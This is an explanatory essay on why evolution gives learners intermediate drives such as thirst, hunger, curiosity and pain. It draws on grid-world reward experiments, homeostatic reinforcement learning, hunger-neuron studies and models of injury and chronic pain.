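They varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan, and looked for the best combination of the two rewards at each setting. With no planning, the bird moved at random and no reward made any difference. With eight steps or more, it could plan its way to any worm, and the extra reward gave no advantage. In between, the extra reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead.

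The advantage disappears because an intermediate reward substitutes for some of the learner's own planning. A learner that could work out all the consequences of a drink would see that drinking makes eating possible, and would drink exactly as often as it should. A separate reward for drinking would then be useless at best, and might lead it to drink too much. For a learner that can't work this out, the thirst penalty encourages drinking, which evolution has favoured over many generations, and the learner benefits without having to understand why.

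A learner would need knowledge as well as computing power to be unlimited in this sense. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that wanting as many descendants as possible would be the best goal for an agent that fully understood how the world works. The time spent learning also matters, because fitness is measured over the whole life. In the boxes experiment, a learner with an unlimited life in an unchanging world could eventually have learned the best behaviour from a fitness-based reward, but it would have been hungry for a long time first.

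The effect can be very large when the learner lacks information. In another version of the worm experiment, the bird can see a worm only when it is on the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. Singh and colleagues report the average number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps:

| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
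| Best mixture of eating and doing something different | 408.7 |

The bird with the fitness-based reward did worse than one that moved at random, because it expected food where it had found food before and got stuck. Random movement is the fairer baseline, and the bird with the best reward still found almost seven times as many worms as the random one. That reward gave far more weight to doing something different than to eating. Sorg and colleagues also tested a bird that kept track of where it had looked, which found about 50% more worms than the one with the best reward. So the extra reward made up for much of the missing memory, but not all.

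Which drive helps depends on the learner's limits. In a third world, a dark room in the middle confused the bird, which couldn't tell the room's two squares apart. The best reward there penalised going where the bird's predictions were poor and gave a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. The bird learned to take the long way round, and ate more than six times as many worms as with a reward only for eating. Almost the same reward worked well in a world where a giant fan blew the bird off course. In another world, the best addition was a reward for seeking the unfamiliar.

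The claim that an unlimited agent gains nothing from such rewards is officially a conjecture, and only the experiment with planning depth tests it directly. But the argument for it is strong, since no other reward can improve an agent that already gets as much fitness as possible. We learn more from the experiments about limited learners, because it wasn't obvious beforehand that such simple additions would make up so much of the difference.

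### Capture the flag

These grids have at most a few dozen squares. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known larger case, in which researchers at the company DeepMind trained agents to play a version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Two teams each try to steal the other's flag, on maps that change from match to match, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the picture on the screen and the points they scored.

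Winning served as fitness, but an agent learns whether it has won only after thousands of actions. So each agent also had its own rewards for events that score points, such as capturing a flag, and the strength of these rewards evolved. The researchers trained 30 agents together. Each learned from its own rewards, and occasionally a mutated copy of a better agent replaced one that was doing badly.

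Agents whose only reward was winning learned nothing. Agents with rewards that people had tuned by hand improved, but levelled off below the standard of strong human players. The agents with evolved rewards played much better than those players. On new maps, a pair of them captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Two professional game testers won only a quarter of their games against one pair, even after practising against it for 12 hours.

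The failure of the agents that learned only from winning is the clearest evidence here for the credit assignment problem. The lead over hand-tuned rewards is harder to interpret, because the best agents also had a more elaborate memory, and evolution adjusted other settings, such as how fast they learned. These agents also aimed more accurately than people and reacted in about half the time, though they still won more often than humans when Jaderberg and colleagues made their aim worse. The evolution also differed from that of animals, because an agent that replaced a weaker one was a copy of a trained player and started with its skills, whereas a chick doesn't inherit what its parents learned.

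### Evolving the learner instead of the goal

Evolution can also speed up learning without giving the learner any goals. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved the initial connections of neural networks. Each network trained briefly on a task, and the ones that did best afterwards became parents. Their offspring inherited the connections from before training, with small random changes, so nothing learned was passed on.

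On a pole-balancing task, the evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 of a possible 1,000 steps, no better than untrained ones. On a second task, in which networks learned facts about plants and animals, they also seemed to make no progress over 4,000 generations. But evolution had made them faster at learning this second task. When the researchers let them train for longer, they needed only 148 rounds of training, compared with 1,597 for networks that hadn't evolved.

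The journal *eLife*, which published the work as a preprint with its reviews, calls the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked how much of the effect was due to selection, and wanted a comparison with networks that simply train a little, change at random and train again. Another thought the method largely rediscovered earlier ones. The networks also gained their speed on the same task they had evolved for, with the right answers supplied, so the result provides little evidence about how they would cope with unforeseen situations.

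In Ackley and Littman's experiment, the action networks evolved as well as the goals, so some of the benefit may have come from action networks that were easy to train rather than from good goals. The fruit flies that evolved to learn more easily about smells than colours are a similar case.

### From grid worlds to animals

Batali and Grundy warn that in worlds full of simulated food and predators, it is often unclear how much the result depends on the details. The thirst penalty, for example, was 0.04 in a grid where thirst returns after about ten steps, and there is no reason to expect that number, or even that ratio of thirst to hunger, in a rat.

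The experimenters also chose the candidate rewards. On the grid with food and water, they let the reward depend only on hunger and thirst, so a thirst penalty was one of the few things the search could have found. They gave the bird a reward for doing something different because they suspected it would help. In both cases the search only set the strength of each reward. No one chose which quantities could affect the rewards of an animal's ancestors, although Niekum's result with the irrelevant variables makes this difference less of a worry.

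The general conclusion about limited learners applies to animals much better than the numbers do. It requires only short lives, incomplete information and a modest ability to plan, which all animals have. An animal like that will often leave more descendants if it wants to drink, keep warm and explore than if it wants only descendants.

Most of these experiments don't test whether a learner with evolved rewards also does better than an animal with fixed responses. Singh's grids held only learners, which differed only in their rewards. None of them could die of thirst, however long they took to find the water, and being able to learn had no drawbacks, so the experiment left out the disadvantages of learning that favour fixed responses. Ackley and Littman's creatures could die of their mistakes, so their experiment, although the oldest of these, comes closest to the conditions under which evolution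 selects between learning and fixed responses.

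## How does hunger turn a bodily deficit into learned behaviour?

Singh and colleagues found the best thirst penalty for their grid world by testing thousands of reward functions. An animal has to get its rewards from the state of its own body. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a lack of food or water produces a drive, and that the animal learns to repeat whatever reduces that drive. A hungry rat that presses a lever and gets a pellet becomes slightly less hungry, so it presses the lever again. It would learn to pull a chain or run through a maze for the same reason.

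This theory, called drive reduction, dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. It fits the view that hunger sets a goal but not the means of reaching it. But in experiments, some things were rewarding even though they met no need, and some ways of meeting a need were hardly rewarding.

### The trouble with drive reduction

Rats will work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. They will also press a lever for a pulse of current to certain parts of the brain, which does nothing for the rest of the body. Conversely, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) describes a 1952 experiment in which rats quickly learned to run down an alley for milk they could drink, but after several trials still showed no interest in running for milk that went straight into the stomach.

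An experiment on thirst published in 1969 more clearly separated the effect of water on learning from its effect on when an animal stops drinking. Thirsty birds learned to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and through a tube into the stomach in another. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked it more and more, then slowed down as they filled up. The second group never switched to it, although it would have relieved their thirst just as well. Water had to pass through the mouth for the birds to learn, but water by either route helped make them stop. Birds that got their water by different mixtures of the two routes all stopped after the same total amount.

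Hull's theory also didn't explain why animals often eat and drink before they are short of anything, or why people work for money, which doesn't relieve hunger until they spend it.

### Reward as a change in drive

Hull's idea can survive most of these findings with some help from reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the quantities that a body regulates, such as blood sugar, water and temperature. Each has a set point, the level at which the body keeps it. If *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the current levels and *h*₁\*, *h*₂\* and so on the set points, then

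drive = (|*h*₁\* − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*h*₂\* − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

reward = drive before − drive after.

The drive here is one number for the whole body, to which hunger, thirst and other needs contribute. It is zero when every bodily variable is at its set point. The exponents *n* and *m* determine how quickly it grows and how the needs combine.

With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers of the deficits. If food is the only deficit, the drive is that deficit squared. The table shows the reward in four conditions for a meal that supplies 3 units of food.

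| Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| 6 | 6 | 50.9 | 37.1 | 13.8 |

The same meal is worth three times as much at a deficit of 6 as at a deficit of 3, so a hungrier animal should work harder for it. When each pellet requires more lever presses than the last, hungrier rats do keep pressing for longer before they give up.

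At a deficit of 0, the meal takes the animal past its set point and counts as a punishment. An animal with this reward therefore stops eating when it is full, without a separate rule for stopping.

In the last row, thirst roughly halves the value of the meal. Thirsty animals do respond less to food, and hungry ones show less sexual behaviour. This also helps with a difficulty Rolls raised about calibrating rewards. An animal with a water deficit of 6 and a food deficit of 3 gets a reward of about 24.4 from drinking 3 units and about 1.1 from eating 3 units, so it should look for water first. Evolution would still have to set the units, because the formula doesn't determine how much water matters as much as a gram of food.

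This pattern depends on both exponents. If the drive were simply the size of the food deficit, the meal's reward would be 3 at either level of hunger. If the drive were the sum of the squared deficits, without the root, the reward would be 27 whether or not the animal was thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin chose the exponents to make the formula match what psychologists already knew about animals, so the match is only modest evidence for the theory.

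Two of its other predictions are riskier. Older models calculated reward as meal size multiplied by the animal's hunger, so a bigger meal always gave more reward. With the drive function above, a 9-unit meal at a deficit of 6 overshoots by 3 and gives a reward of 27, the same as a 3-unit meal, and a 12-unit meal gives no reward.

Keramati and Gutkin also predict a burst of pressing when a lever that has delivered 1 gram of food per press for an hour starts delivering only an eighth of a gram. The animal expects a full gram, is still short after pressing, and presses several more times to reach its set point before it settles down. An animal that presses whenever its energy falls below a threshold should simply switch from a slow, steady rate to a faster one.

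### Learning from a taste

As it stands, the formula rewards an animal only once food has changed its body, which may be hours after the meal. A delay that long would make credit assignment hard. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste, smell and other sensations to estimate what the food will do:

reward = drive now − drive expected after the food takes effect.

The body still changes according to what the food actually contains. This explains why milk in the stomach, which the rats couldn't taste, was a poor reward, and why the thirsty birds learned from the water in their mouths but stopped because of the water in their bodies. Simulated agents with this reward reproduced both results. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its taste leads the brain to expect energy that the saccharin doesn't provide.

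The explanation of saccharin may be too convenient, because Keramati and Gutkin allow the estimate to be either learned or inherited. If animals learn what a sweet taste predicts, saccharin should lose its appeal once they have had enough of it without getting any energy, but it might not if the estimate is inherited. The theory also doesn't explain why rats work for brain stimulation, though perhaps the current imitates the reward signal.

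Animals can also learn from a drink's effects on the body. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of the theory, cites a 2022 experiment that separated a drink's effects in the mouth from its effects after absorption. Mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them, much as an animal short of a vitamin comes to prefer a food that improves its condition.

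Money is easier to explain because a coin can gain value by leading to food, just as taking the cloth gained value for the kitchen robot.

Some evidence also suggests that brains connect the two systems. Dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain respond immediately to unexpected food, before it is digested, and many neuroscientists think they signal prediction errors. Ghrelin, a hormone that rises with hunger, makes these neurons more active, while leptin and insulin, which reflect stores of fat and carbohydrate, make them less active.

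### Why seeking reward keeps the body steady

Keramati and Gutkin prove that, under their definition of reward, pursuing rewards and keeping the body stable are the same aim.

Call the drive at the start *D*₀, the drive after one step *D*₁, and so on. Animals usually care less about later rewards, so let each step of delay multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The total reward is

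(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

*D*₁ appears twice, once as −*D*₁ and once as +γ*D*₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)*D*₁. The same happens to each later drive, so if the animal ends at its set point, the sum telescopes to

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …).

The last bracket is the animal's total deviation from the set point, with later deviations discounted. Because the animal can't change *D*₀ and 1 − γ is positive, it gets the most reward by minimising this total.

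If the discount factor γ is 1, all the terms cancel except the drive at the start and the drive at the end. Suppose two animals both have a food deficit of 6. One eats 3 units, then another 3, and then stays full. The other misses a meal, which raises its deficit to 9, and then eats 6 units followed by 3.

| | Drive after each step | Reward at each step | Total without discounting | Total with γ = 0.9 |
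|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats at once | 9, 0, 0 | 27, 9, 0 | 36 | 35.1 |
| Misses a meal | 81, 9, 0 | −45, 72, 9 | 36 | 27.1 |

Without discounting, the second animal regains all the reward it lost by going hungry, so the safer route earns no more reward overall. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, which would explain why they do.

That conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If the reward at each step were minus the current drive, the first animal's rewards would total −9 and the second's −90, so the safer route would have the higher total without any discounting. The proof therefore shows only that an animal with Keramati and Gutkin's reward has to discount.

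Keeping total deviation low can mean accepting a larger deviation for a while. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever. Body temperature moves away from its normal level, but the heat helps fight the infection, so the immune system returns to normal sooner.

An animal also has to avoid extreme bodily states that would kill it before it could learn from them. Keramati and Gutkin simulated a learner that could raise or lower a single bodily quantity by one unit at a time, starting 30 units from the set point with no prior knowledge. It was unlikely to drift much further away, because at first the chance of taking ten steps in the wrong direction in a row was only about one in a thousand. Each wrong step also brought a punishment, which made the same step less likely next time. Over a million steps, this learner never got more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 others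 that each took 1,500 steps, the furthest any got was 61 units.

Mistakes can kill a learner, but it has time to learn from them if the danger comes gradually. An animal can learn from getting a little colder with each wrong turn, but not from eating a deadly mushroom.

### Shivering before the cold

A thermostat turns on the heating after the room has cooled, but animals can learn to respond before they get cold. If a signal regularly comes before cold, they start to shiver at the signal, and their temperature rises above normal. This was a problem for Hull's drive-reduction theory, because an animal at its normal temperature increases its drive by warming up.

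Yoshida and colleagues simulate this behaviour with an agent whose temperature drops after a bell rings. The agent can choose whether to shiver when nothing is happening, when the bell rings, and when the cold arrives. At first its temperature falls well below normal on every trial. With practice it learns to shiver at the bell, but not when nothing is happening, and on average its temperature stays close to its set point.

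A simple calculation shows why it helps the agent to warm itself before the cold arrives. Suppose the cold lowers the agent's temperature by 2 degrees, the drive is the square of its deviation from normal, and its temperature returns to normal one step later. When the agent hears the bell, it can warm itself by 0, 1 or 2 degrees.

| Warming at the bell | Deviation after the bell | Deviation in the cold | Total reward with γ = 0.9 |
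|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.36 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | −0.19 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | −0.40 |

Being 1 degree off twice is better than being 2 degrees off once, because the drive grows with the square of the deviation. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when γ is close to 1, the best response is to warm up by about half the coming drop. With no discounting (γ = 1), all three choices give a total reward of zero, so the agent has no reason to prepare.

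Rats show the same pattern with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, a distinctive cue came before each daily injection, and over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, evidently because they had learned to compensate in advance.

Shivering is an inherited response, so in this example the animal attaches an old response to a new signal. The theory would support the case for built-in goals more directly if animals could learn to take any suitable action in advance, such as pressing a lever for warmth when they hear the bell. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can. They describe the rival theory, predictive homeostasis, as treating responses made in advance only as reflexes.

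### Neurons for hunger

When a mouse is short of energy, a group of cells becomes active in its hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. These cells are called AgRP neurons, after a protein they produce. Researchers can make a full mouse eat voraciously by activating them, and can stop a mouse from eating by silencing or destroying them.

Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, tested whether activity in hunger neurons is pleasant or unpleasant by looking at what mice learned from it. Mice avoided having the neurons activated, and came to prefer flavours and places they had experienced while the researchers silenced the neurons. They also learned to avoid what went with activation of thirst neurons. This looks very like learning from relief, as in Hull's theory. A Stanford study of thirst neurons produced similar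 evidence, and Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* presents it as support for drive reduction, at least for thirst.

But the relief comes earlier than Hull would have expected. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, gave the neurons of living mice a protein that glows when cells are active, and measured the light through an optical fibre. When a food pellet appeared in a hungry mouse's cage, the activity dropped within seconds, though they had expected it to fall gradually as the mouse ate. On average, 96% of the change was over before the first bite. The mice needed no training for this, and a rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect.

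The size of the drop depended on both the food and how hungry the mouse was. In mice that had fasted overnight, ordinary pellets reduced the signal by 37% and peanut butter reduced it by 54%. Mice that had eaten freely didn't respond to the pellets, but peanut butter still reduced their signal by 24%. When fasted mice could smell peanut butter hidden under the cage but couldn't see or reach it, the signal fell by only 12% and recovered within eight minutes. If the researchers took the pellet away, the signal also recovered, but about ten times more slowly than it had fallen.

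The mouse is as short of energy after seeing the pellet as before, so the neurons can't be tracking only its current deficit. That deficit still matters, since pellets had no effect on mice that weren't hungry. The activity seems to reflect what the mouse will lack after the meal it can now expect. Keramati and Gutkin already use taste as a substitute for digestion when they calculate reward, but their drive depends only on the body's present state. To match the neurons, the drive would also have to depend on the body's predicted state.

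The telescoping sum may explain why mice eat food rather than just look at it, even if relief at the sight of food is rewarding. When a mouse doesn't eat, the activity returns, and this increase cancels the earlier relief apart from the effect of discounting. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that mice learn from experience that hunger comes back if they find food and don't eat it.

Mice keep eating after these neurons have gone quiet, which needs a further explanation. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen and colleagues (2016) activated the neurons before food was available and then stopped. The mice still ate more when food arrived. They also came to prefer foods they had received after this treatment, and a single trial was enough to make them overeat such a food later. So the neurons seem to have a lasting effect that makes food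 more attractive. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (Chen, Essner and colleagues, 2019) links the neurons' effect on eating to prolonged signalling by neuropeptide Y, a chemical they release.

Researchers still dispute whether hunger works because ending it is a relief or because it makes food better. *Obesity* (2021), a medical review, suggests that activating the neurons may be unpleasant when there is no food available and rewarding when there is. The two sets of experiments differed in roughly this way, so both could be right.

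### Learning what food is worth

Research by the psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson suggests that a hungry animal often has to learn to want what would feed it, a process called incentive learning.

Keramati and Gutkin report that a change in an animal's needs doesn't change its goal-directed actions until it has experienced the outcome in its new condition. Suppose a rat that has never been very hungry learns to press a lever for sugar pellets, and then misses several meals. Although it knows that the lever produces pellets and its body now needs them more, it presses harder only after it has eaten some while hungry and found out how good they are.

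In Rolls's test for goal-directed action, the animal eats until it is full, which gives it a chance to learn that the food is worth less in that state.

Other kinds of behaviour respond to hunger differently. Reactions to a signal for food, such as salivating at a bell, change as soon as the animal's needs change, and this can happen even if the animal has never eaten that food in its present state. Habits respond least to changes in need.

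Some researchers think hunger strengthens all habits at once, including habits of looking for water. Keramati and Gutkin treat this as a rough way to correct the values of habitual actions when the drive changes. If an animal formed its habits at a drive of 9 and the drive is now 36, it multiplies the value of every habitual action by four. They argue that this gives the right values only if all the animal's deficits have grown in the same proportion. If only hunger has grown, the animal will also look too hard for water.

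These differences matter for the claim that hunger is a built-in goal. Under the formula for reward, an animal can work out from its current state how much good a food would do it. That fits the reactions to signals, but for goal-directed actions, which show the most plasticity, the animal seems to need experience. Perhaps evolution makes food taste good to a hungry animal, and the animal learns for itself that hunger is a reason to get a particular food.

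### Looking for food and taking risks

Hunger also changes how animals search. Mice with active AgRP neurons forage intensively and will work for food, and Chen and colleagues think the neurons' main function is to help animals find food. If so, the drop in activity would end the search once the animal has found food. Zachary Knight, whose laboratory at UCSF did the work, said in a university news release (2015) that a drug acting on these neurons might affect "the decision to go to the grocery store" more than the decision to take another bite.

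AgRP neurons may also help animals remember where food is. In *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* (2021), researchers destroyed most of these neurons in newborn mice. The mice later did badly in a Y-shaped maze and on a board with food hidden in some of its holes, both of which required them to learn where the food was. They did normally in a water maze and a test of learned fear, so their memory wasn't poor in general. They may have cared less about food and so paid less attention to where it was. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because the study also cites evidence that activating the neurons in normal mice improves their memory for places with food.

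The drive function suggests another reason for a hungry animal to explore. Suppose the animal uses 0.1 units of energy searching a place without finding food. It loses about 0.6 in reward if its deficit is 3, and about 1.2 if its deficit is 6. A place without food therefore loses value faster for a hungrier animal, which should move on sooner. In the grid worlds, mildly unpleasant hunger had a similar effect on learners that had not yet found any food.

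Searching is harder when an animal has several needs at once. As Yoshida and colleagues point out, an animal that has found water but no food has to keep returning to drink while it explores. The best way to do this is still an open problem for the theory.

Predictions about risk come from the shape of the drive function. If an animal's only deficit is a food deficit of *d*, a meal of *k* units gives a reward of 2*dk* − *k*². At a deficit of 6, a certain meal of 3 units gives a reward of 27. A gamble with an equal chance of 6 units or nothing gives 36 or 0, which averages 18, so the animal should take the certain meal. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, agents learned to prefer a place with a steady supply of food to one with the same average supply but more variation.

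With these exponents, the gamble is worth 9 less than the certain meal however hungry the animal is. But at a deficit of 12 the certain meal is worth 63, so the difference has shrunk from a third of the certain meal's value to a seventh. A very hungry animal should still prefer the certain meal.

The most obvious reason for a starving animal to take risks is that the safe option may not keep it alive. If it will die overnight unless it finds 6 units of food, a guaranteed 3 units won't save it, but a gamble that could yield 6 might. The drive function can't represent this choice because it rises smoothly and has no point at which the animal dies.

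## What do pain and itch do that a simple warning would not?

Pain interrupts what an animal is doing, makes it protect an injury during healing, and leads it to avoid the cause in future. Hunger usually builds up over hours, and an animal can put off eating while it does something else, but an injury often needs a response at once and then care for weeks. Suppose someone running for a bus lands badly on a kerb and sprains an ankle. The pain stops the run, and for the next few weeks it makes them limp, which keeps weight off the torn ligament. Months later, they still look down before they step off a kerb.

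Pain and a dashboard warning light both signal damage, but a driver can see the light, decide the repair can wait, and forget about it. *From Pain to Suffering* (Minsky, 2005) argues that the main function of pain is to make people remove its cause, and that to do this it has to disrupt most of their other goals. If they can't remove the cause, the disruption spreads until they can hardly think about anything else, and Minsky thinks this is what suffering is. He admits that this would be hard to demonstrate.

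Pain doesn't always interrupt straight away. Kononova cites studies of soldiers and emergency patients, some of whom had serious injuries that didn't hurt at first. A soldier who stopped to tend a wound might not survive long enough to benefit from the lesson or the rest. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025), a review of computational research, describes animal studies that explain this kind of pain relief as a decision in which the brain weighs avoiding pain against other goals.

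### Learning without getting hurt too often

An animal that learns only from its own injuries has to get injured to learn. One remedy is an inherited tendency to back away from anything that has come to predict pain. Psychologists call this fixed response Pavlovian, although the animal learns what triggers it. They distinguish it from instrumental learning, in which the animal learns which actions bring good results.

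Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, built simulated agents that combined the two. An instrumental system learned the value of each action from rewards and punishments together. A separate fear system learned only how much pain to expect in each place, and pushed the agent to withdraw. The agent's preference for an action was

(1 − *ω*) × learned value + *ω* × push to withdraw,

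where *ω*, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fear. The researchers trained the withdrawal movements in advance, as a stand-in for evolution.

The agents had to cross a grid to reach a goal worth 1 point. Each painful square took away 0.1 points, and one move in ten went in the wrong direction. Over 1,000 attempts, an agent with a fear strength of 0.5 suffered less pain than one without fear, but it took more steps to reach the goal. An agent with a fear strength of 0.9 did badly on both measures. It avoided so much of the grid that it had trouble finding the goal, and each attempt continued until it got there.

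A T-shaped maze shows why the fear matters. The left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, but reaching the larger reward involved at least 0.5 of pain. The right arm was still slightly better after accounting for the pain and the longer wait. An agent without fear chose the two arms about equally often, and the more fearful an agent was, the more often it chose the left. Fearful agents remembered pain separately from rewards, so a large reward afterwards couldn't cancel the memory of the pain. This lowers an agent's score in a maze, but it makes more sense for an animal that could die of its injuries before it reaches the reward.

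Mahajan and colleagues also tested an agent whose fear increased with the average size of its recent prediction errors, so it was cautious while the errors were large and bolder as they shrank. On the first grid, this agent was almost as safe as the one with a constant fear of 0.5 and reached the goal in far fewer steps. Its fear levelled off at 0.42 because some moves always went astray.

They then looked for the same pattern in 28 people, who met jellyfish in virtual reality and got painful electric shocks. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish changed colour and the person had 2.5 seconds to touch it or pull their hand back. In the first half of the experiment, the person's choice made no difference for two of the four colours, and a shock came half the time. In the second half, the right choice for those colours prevented the shock 80% of the time. If fear depends on uncertainty, people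 should have pulled back faster while they had no control, and more often when touching was the right choice.

The participants learned the task, receiving about 89 shocks on average, compared with the 120 expected from guessing. But the direct measures of their choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect of this kind. The support comes from model fitting, in which a model with variable fear predicted people's behaviour better than one with constant fear or none. The biggest improvement, though, came from adding a fixed preference unrelated to pain, which for most people was a preference for touching the jellyfish.

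The simulations are therefore good evidence that inborn caution can make learning safer and slower, but the evidence that people's caution varies in this way is weak. The researchers also accept that a single learner that gave more weight to punishments might behave much the same. Other work suggests that the tendency may not fade so readily. In five experiments, Ereira, Pujol and colleagues (2021, *Overcoming Pavlovian bias in semantic space*) tried to train people out of the habit of holding back when a cue predicts punishment and acting when one predicts reward. The training failed in most versions of the task, but worked when people learned with words instead of movements.

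### Has it healed yet?

Someone with a sprained ankle can't see the ligament, so they have to judge its condition from how the ankle feels, how it looks and how long ago they hurt it, then decide whether to walk on it. *Homeostasis after injury* (Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour, 2026) models this decision mathematically, building on a 2023 proposal by Seymour and two other colleagues. In the model, the condition of the body is a hidden state. The brain uses noisy signals to form a belief, which is the probability that the injury is still there, and chooses the action with the highest expected value given that belief.

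In their main example, an injured patient considers a demanding activity, such as fetching the shopping. The patient can go, rest, or first test the injury, for instance by bending a sore back. The researchers gave these actions the following values.

| | Still injured | Healed |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding activity | −400 | +100 |
| Rest | +100 | −100 |
| Test the injury | −4 | 0 |

A patient who thinks the chance of injury is 50% would average −150 from the activity and 0 from rest. If they knew whether they were injured, they could get 100 either way. A test takes away only 2 on average, so it is worth doing, and worth repeating until they are fairly sure. This could explain why people keep prodding a bruise or bending a bad back even though it hurts. A patient who had to decide at once should choose the activity only if the chance of injury was below about 29%, because further damage is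 so much worse than an unnecessary rest.

In the model, the lasting ache after an injury equals the patient's degree of belief that the injury is still there, so a patient who is 80% sure hurts twice as much as one who is 40% sure. The sharp pain of a test equals the test's expected penalty, which also depends on that belief. This sharp pain serves as a punishment signal that teaches the patient which actions to avoid. A test can therefore hurt when nothing is wrong, as long as the patient thinks something might be.

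That leads to their hypothesis about chronic pain, which they call information restriction. Suppose someone's back has healed, but they aren't sure it has. They could find out by bending, but if they expect that to hurt a lot, they will keep guarding their back and get very little evidence that it has recovered. So they continue to believe it is injured and, according to the hypothesis, continue to feel pain.

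In the model, the agent gets much stronger evidence about whether it has healed by testing the injury than by doing nothing. When it tests the injury, the average signals from an injured and a healed body are 15 units apart, with a standard deviation of 15. When it does nothing, they are only 5 units apart, with a standard deviation of 30. If the signals follow a bell curve, one typical signal from a healed body would lower a 50% belief that the body is still injured to about 38% after a test, but only to about 49.7% after doing nothing.

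Mahajan and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients who had healed but were unsure of it. When a test carried a penalty of 4 points, the patients tested themselves, learned they were well, and went back to normal activity. When the penalty was 16 points, they preferred to wait, their beliefs hardly changed, and more of them ended up resting unnecessarily. Patients who were nearly certain at first that they were injured also held on to the false belief for longer, even when the penalty was low.

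An older theory, the fear-avoidance model, also says that people in pain become afraid to move and get worse as a result, but it puts more emphasis on muscles weakening from lack of use. The two theories could make different predictions about patients who rest but get clear evidence that they have healed. If lack of information is the problem, that evidence should reduce their pain even before they regain their fitness. Mahajan and colleagues note that among patients with sciatica, a pain that runs down the leg from the lower back, those who also had muscle weakness at the start surprisingly tended to do better. Perhaps returning strength gave them a clear sign of recovery. That explanation came after the finding, so the finding isn't a test of the theory.

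The researchers chose the values in the table more or less arbitrarily and have not yet fitted the model to any patients. In the model, nobody heals or gets worse during an episode. The simulations therefore show that guarding an injury could keep pain going, but not how often it does.

### People who feel no pain, and people who don't mind it

In the model, pain combines a belief about the body with a penalty that affects decisions. Some rare conditions seem to remove one or the other.

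Some people are born insensitive to pain. Gwern describes one of them, Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with unusual mutations who regularly burns and cuts herself doing housework. As a child she broke her arm roller-skating and got no treatment until it had begun to set at an odd angle. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, cites a medical report, apparently of the same woman, that she often smelled her burning flesh before she noticed an injury. People with leprosy or diabetes can lose feeling in their hands and feet later in life and suffer similar damage. Even lying in bed injures someone who doesn't feel the need to turn over.

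These cases are strong evidence that pain prevents injuries, but much weaker evidence that the warning has to hurt, because a person who feels no pain also lacks the information a painless warning would provide. Some of Cameron's accidents may also have other causes, since she is unusually forgetful and people with the most common mutation in one of the affected genes tend not to be anxious.

The Marsili family, whom Gwern also describes, have a different mutation. They feel pain when they hurt themselves, but only for a moment. They avoid the worst injuries of people who feel no pain, but they still break bones and get scars. This is consistent with the idea that brief pain can interrupt an action but can't make someone protect an injury for weeks, though one family isn't enough evidence to establish it.

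In pain asymbolia, people notice pain but don't seem to mind it. In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp objects from blunt ones all over her body, but barely reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her and never tried to get away. In 1988, Berthier and colleagues described six stroke patients who also didn't withdraw from painful stimuli and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. These cases suggest that a warning isn't enough, because the patients had the information and it didn't keep them safe.

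But the evidence is thin. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases. Five of Berthier's six patients also failed to react to spoken threats, so they may have been indifferent to danger in general. The description "seemed incapable" of learning is a clinical impression, not the result of a learning experiment.

Researchers also disagree about the cause of asymbolia. Textbook accounts such as *Pain Perception and Modulation* link it to damage in the insula. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* challenges this by describing a patient who still minded pain after losing most of the insula on both sides, along with two other regions that researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain. The paper also points out that Berthier's patients had damage outside the insula and were tested soon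 after their strokes, and that nobody has replicated the finding. On the other hand, *Pain asymbolia*, a German review of Schilder's eleven cases, suggests that the condition may be more common than doctors assume.

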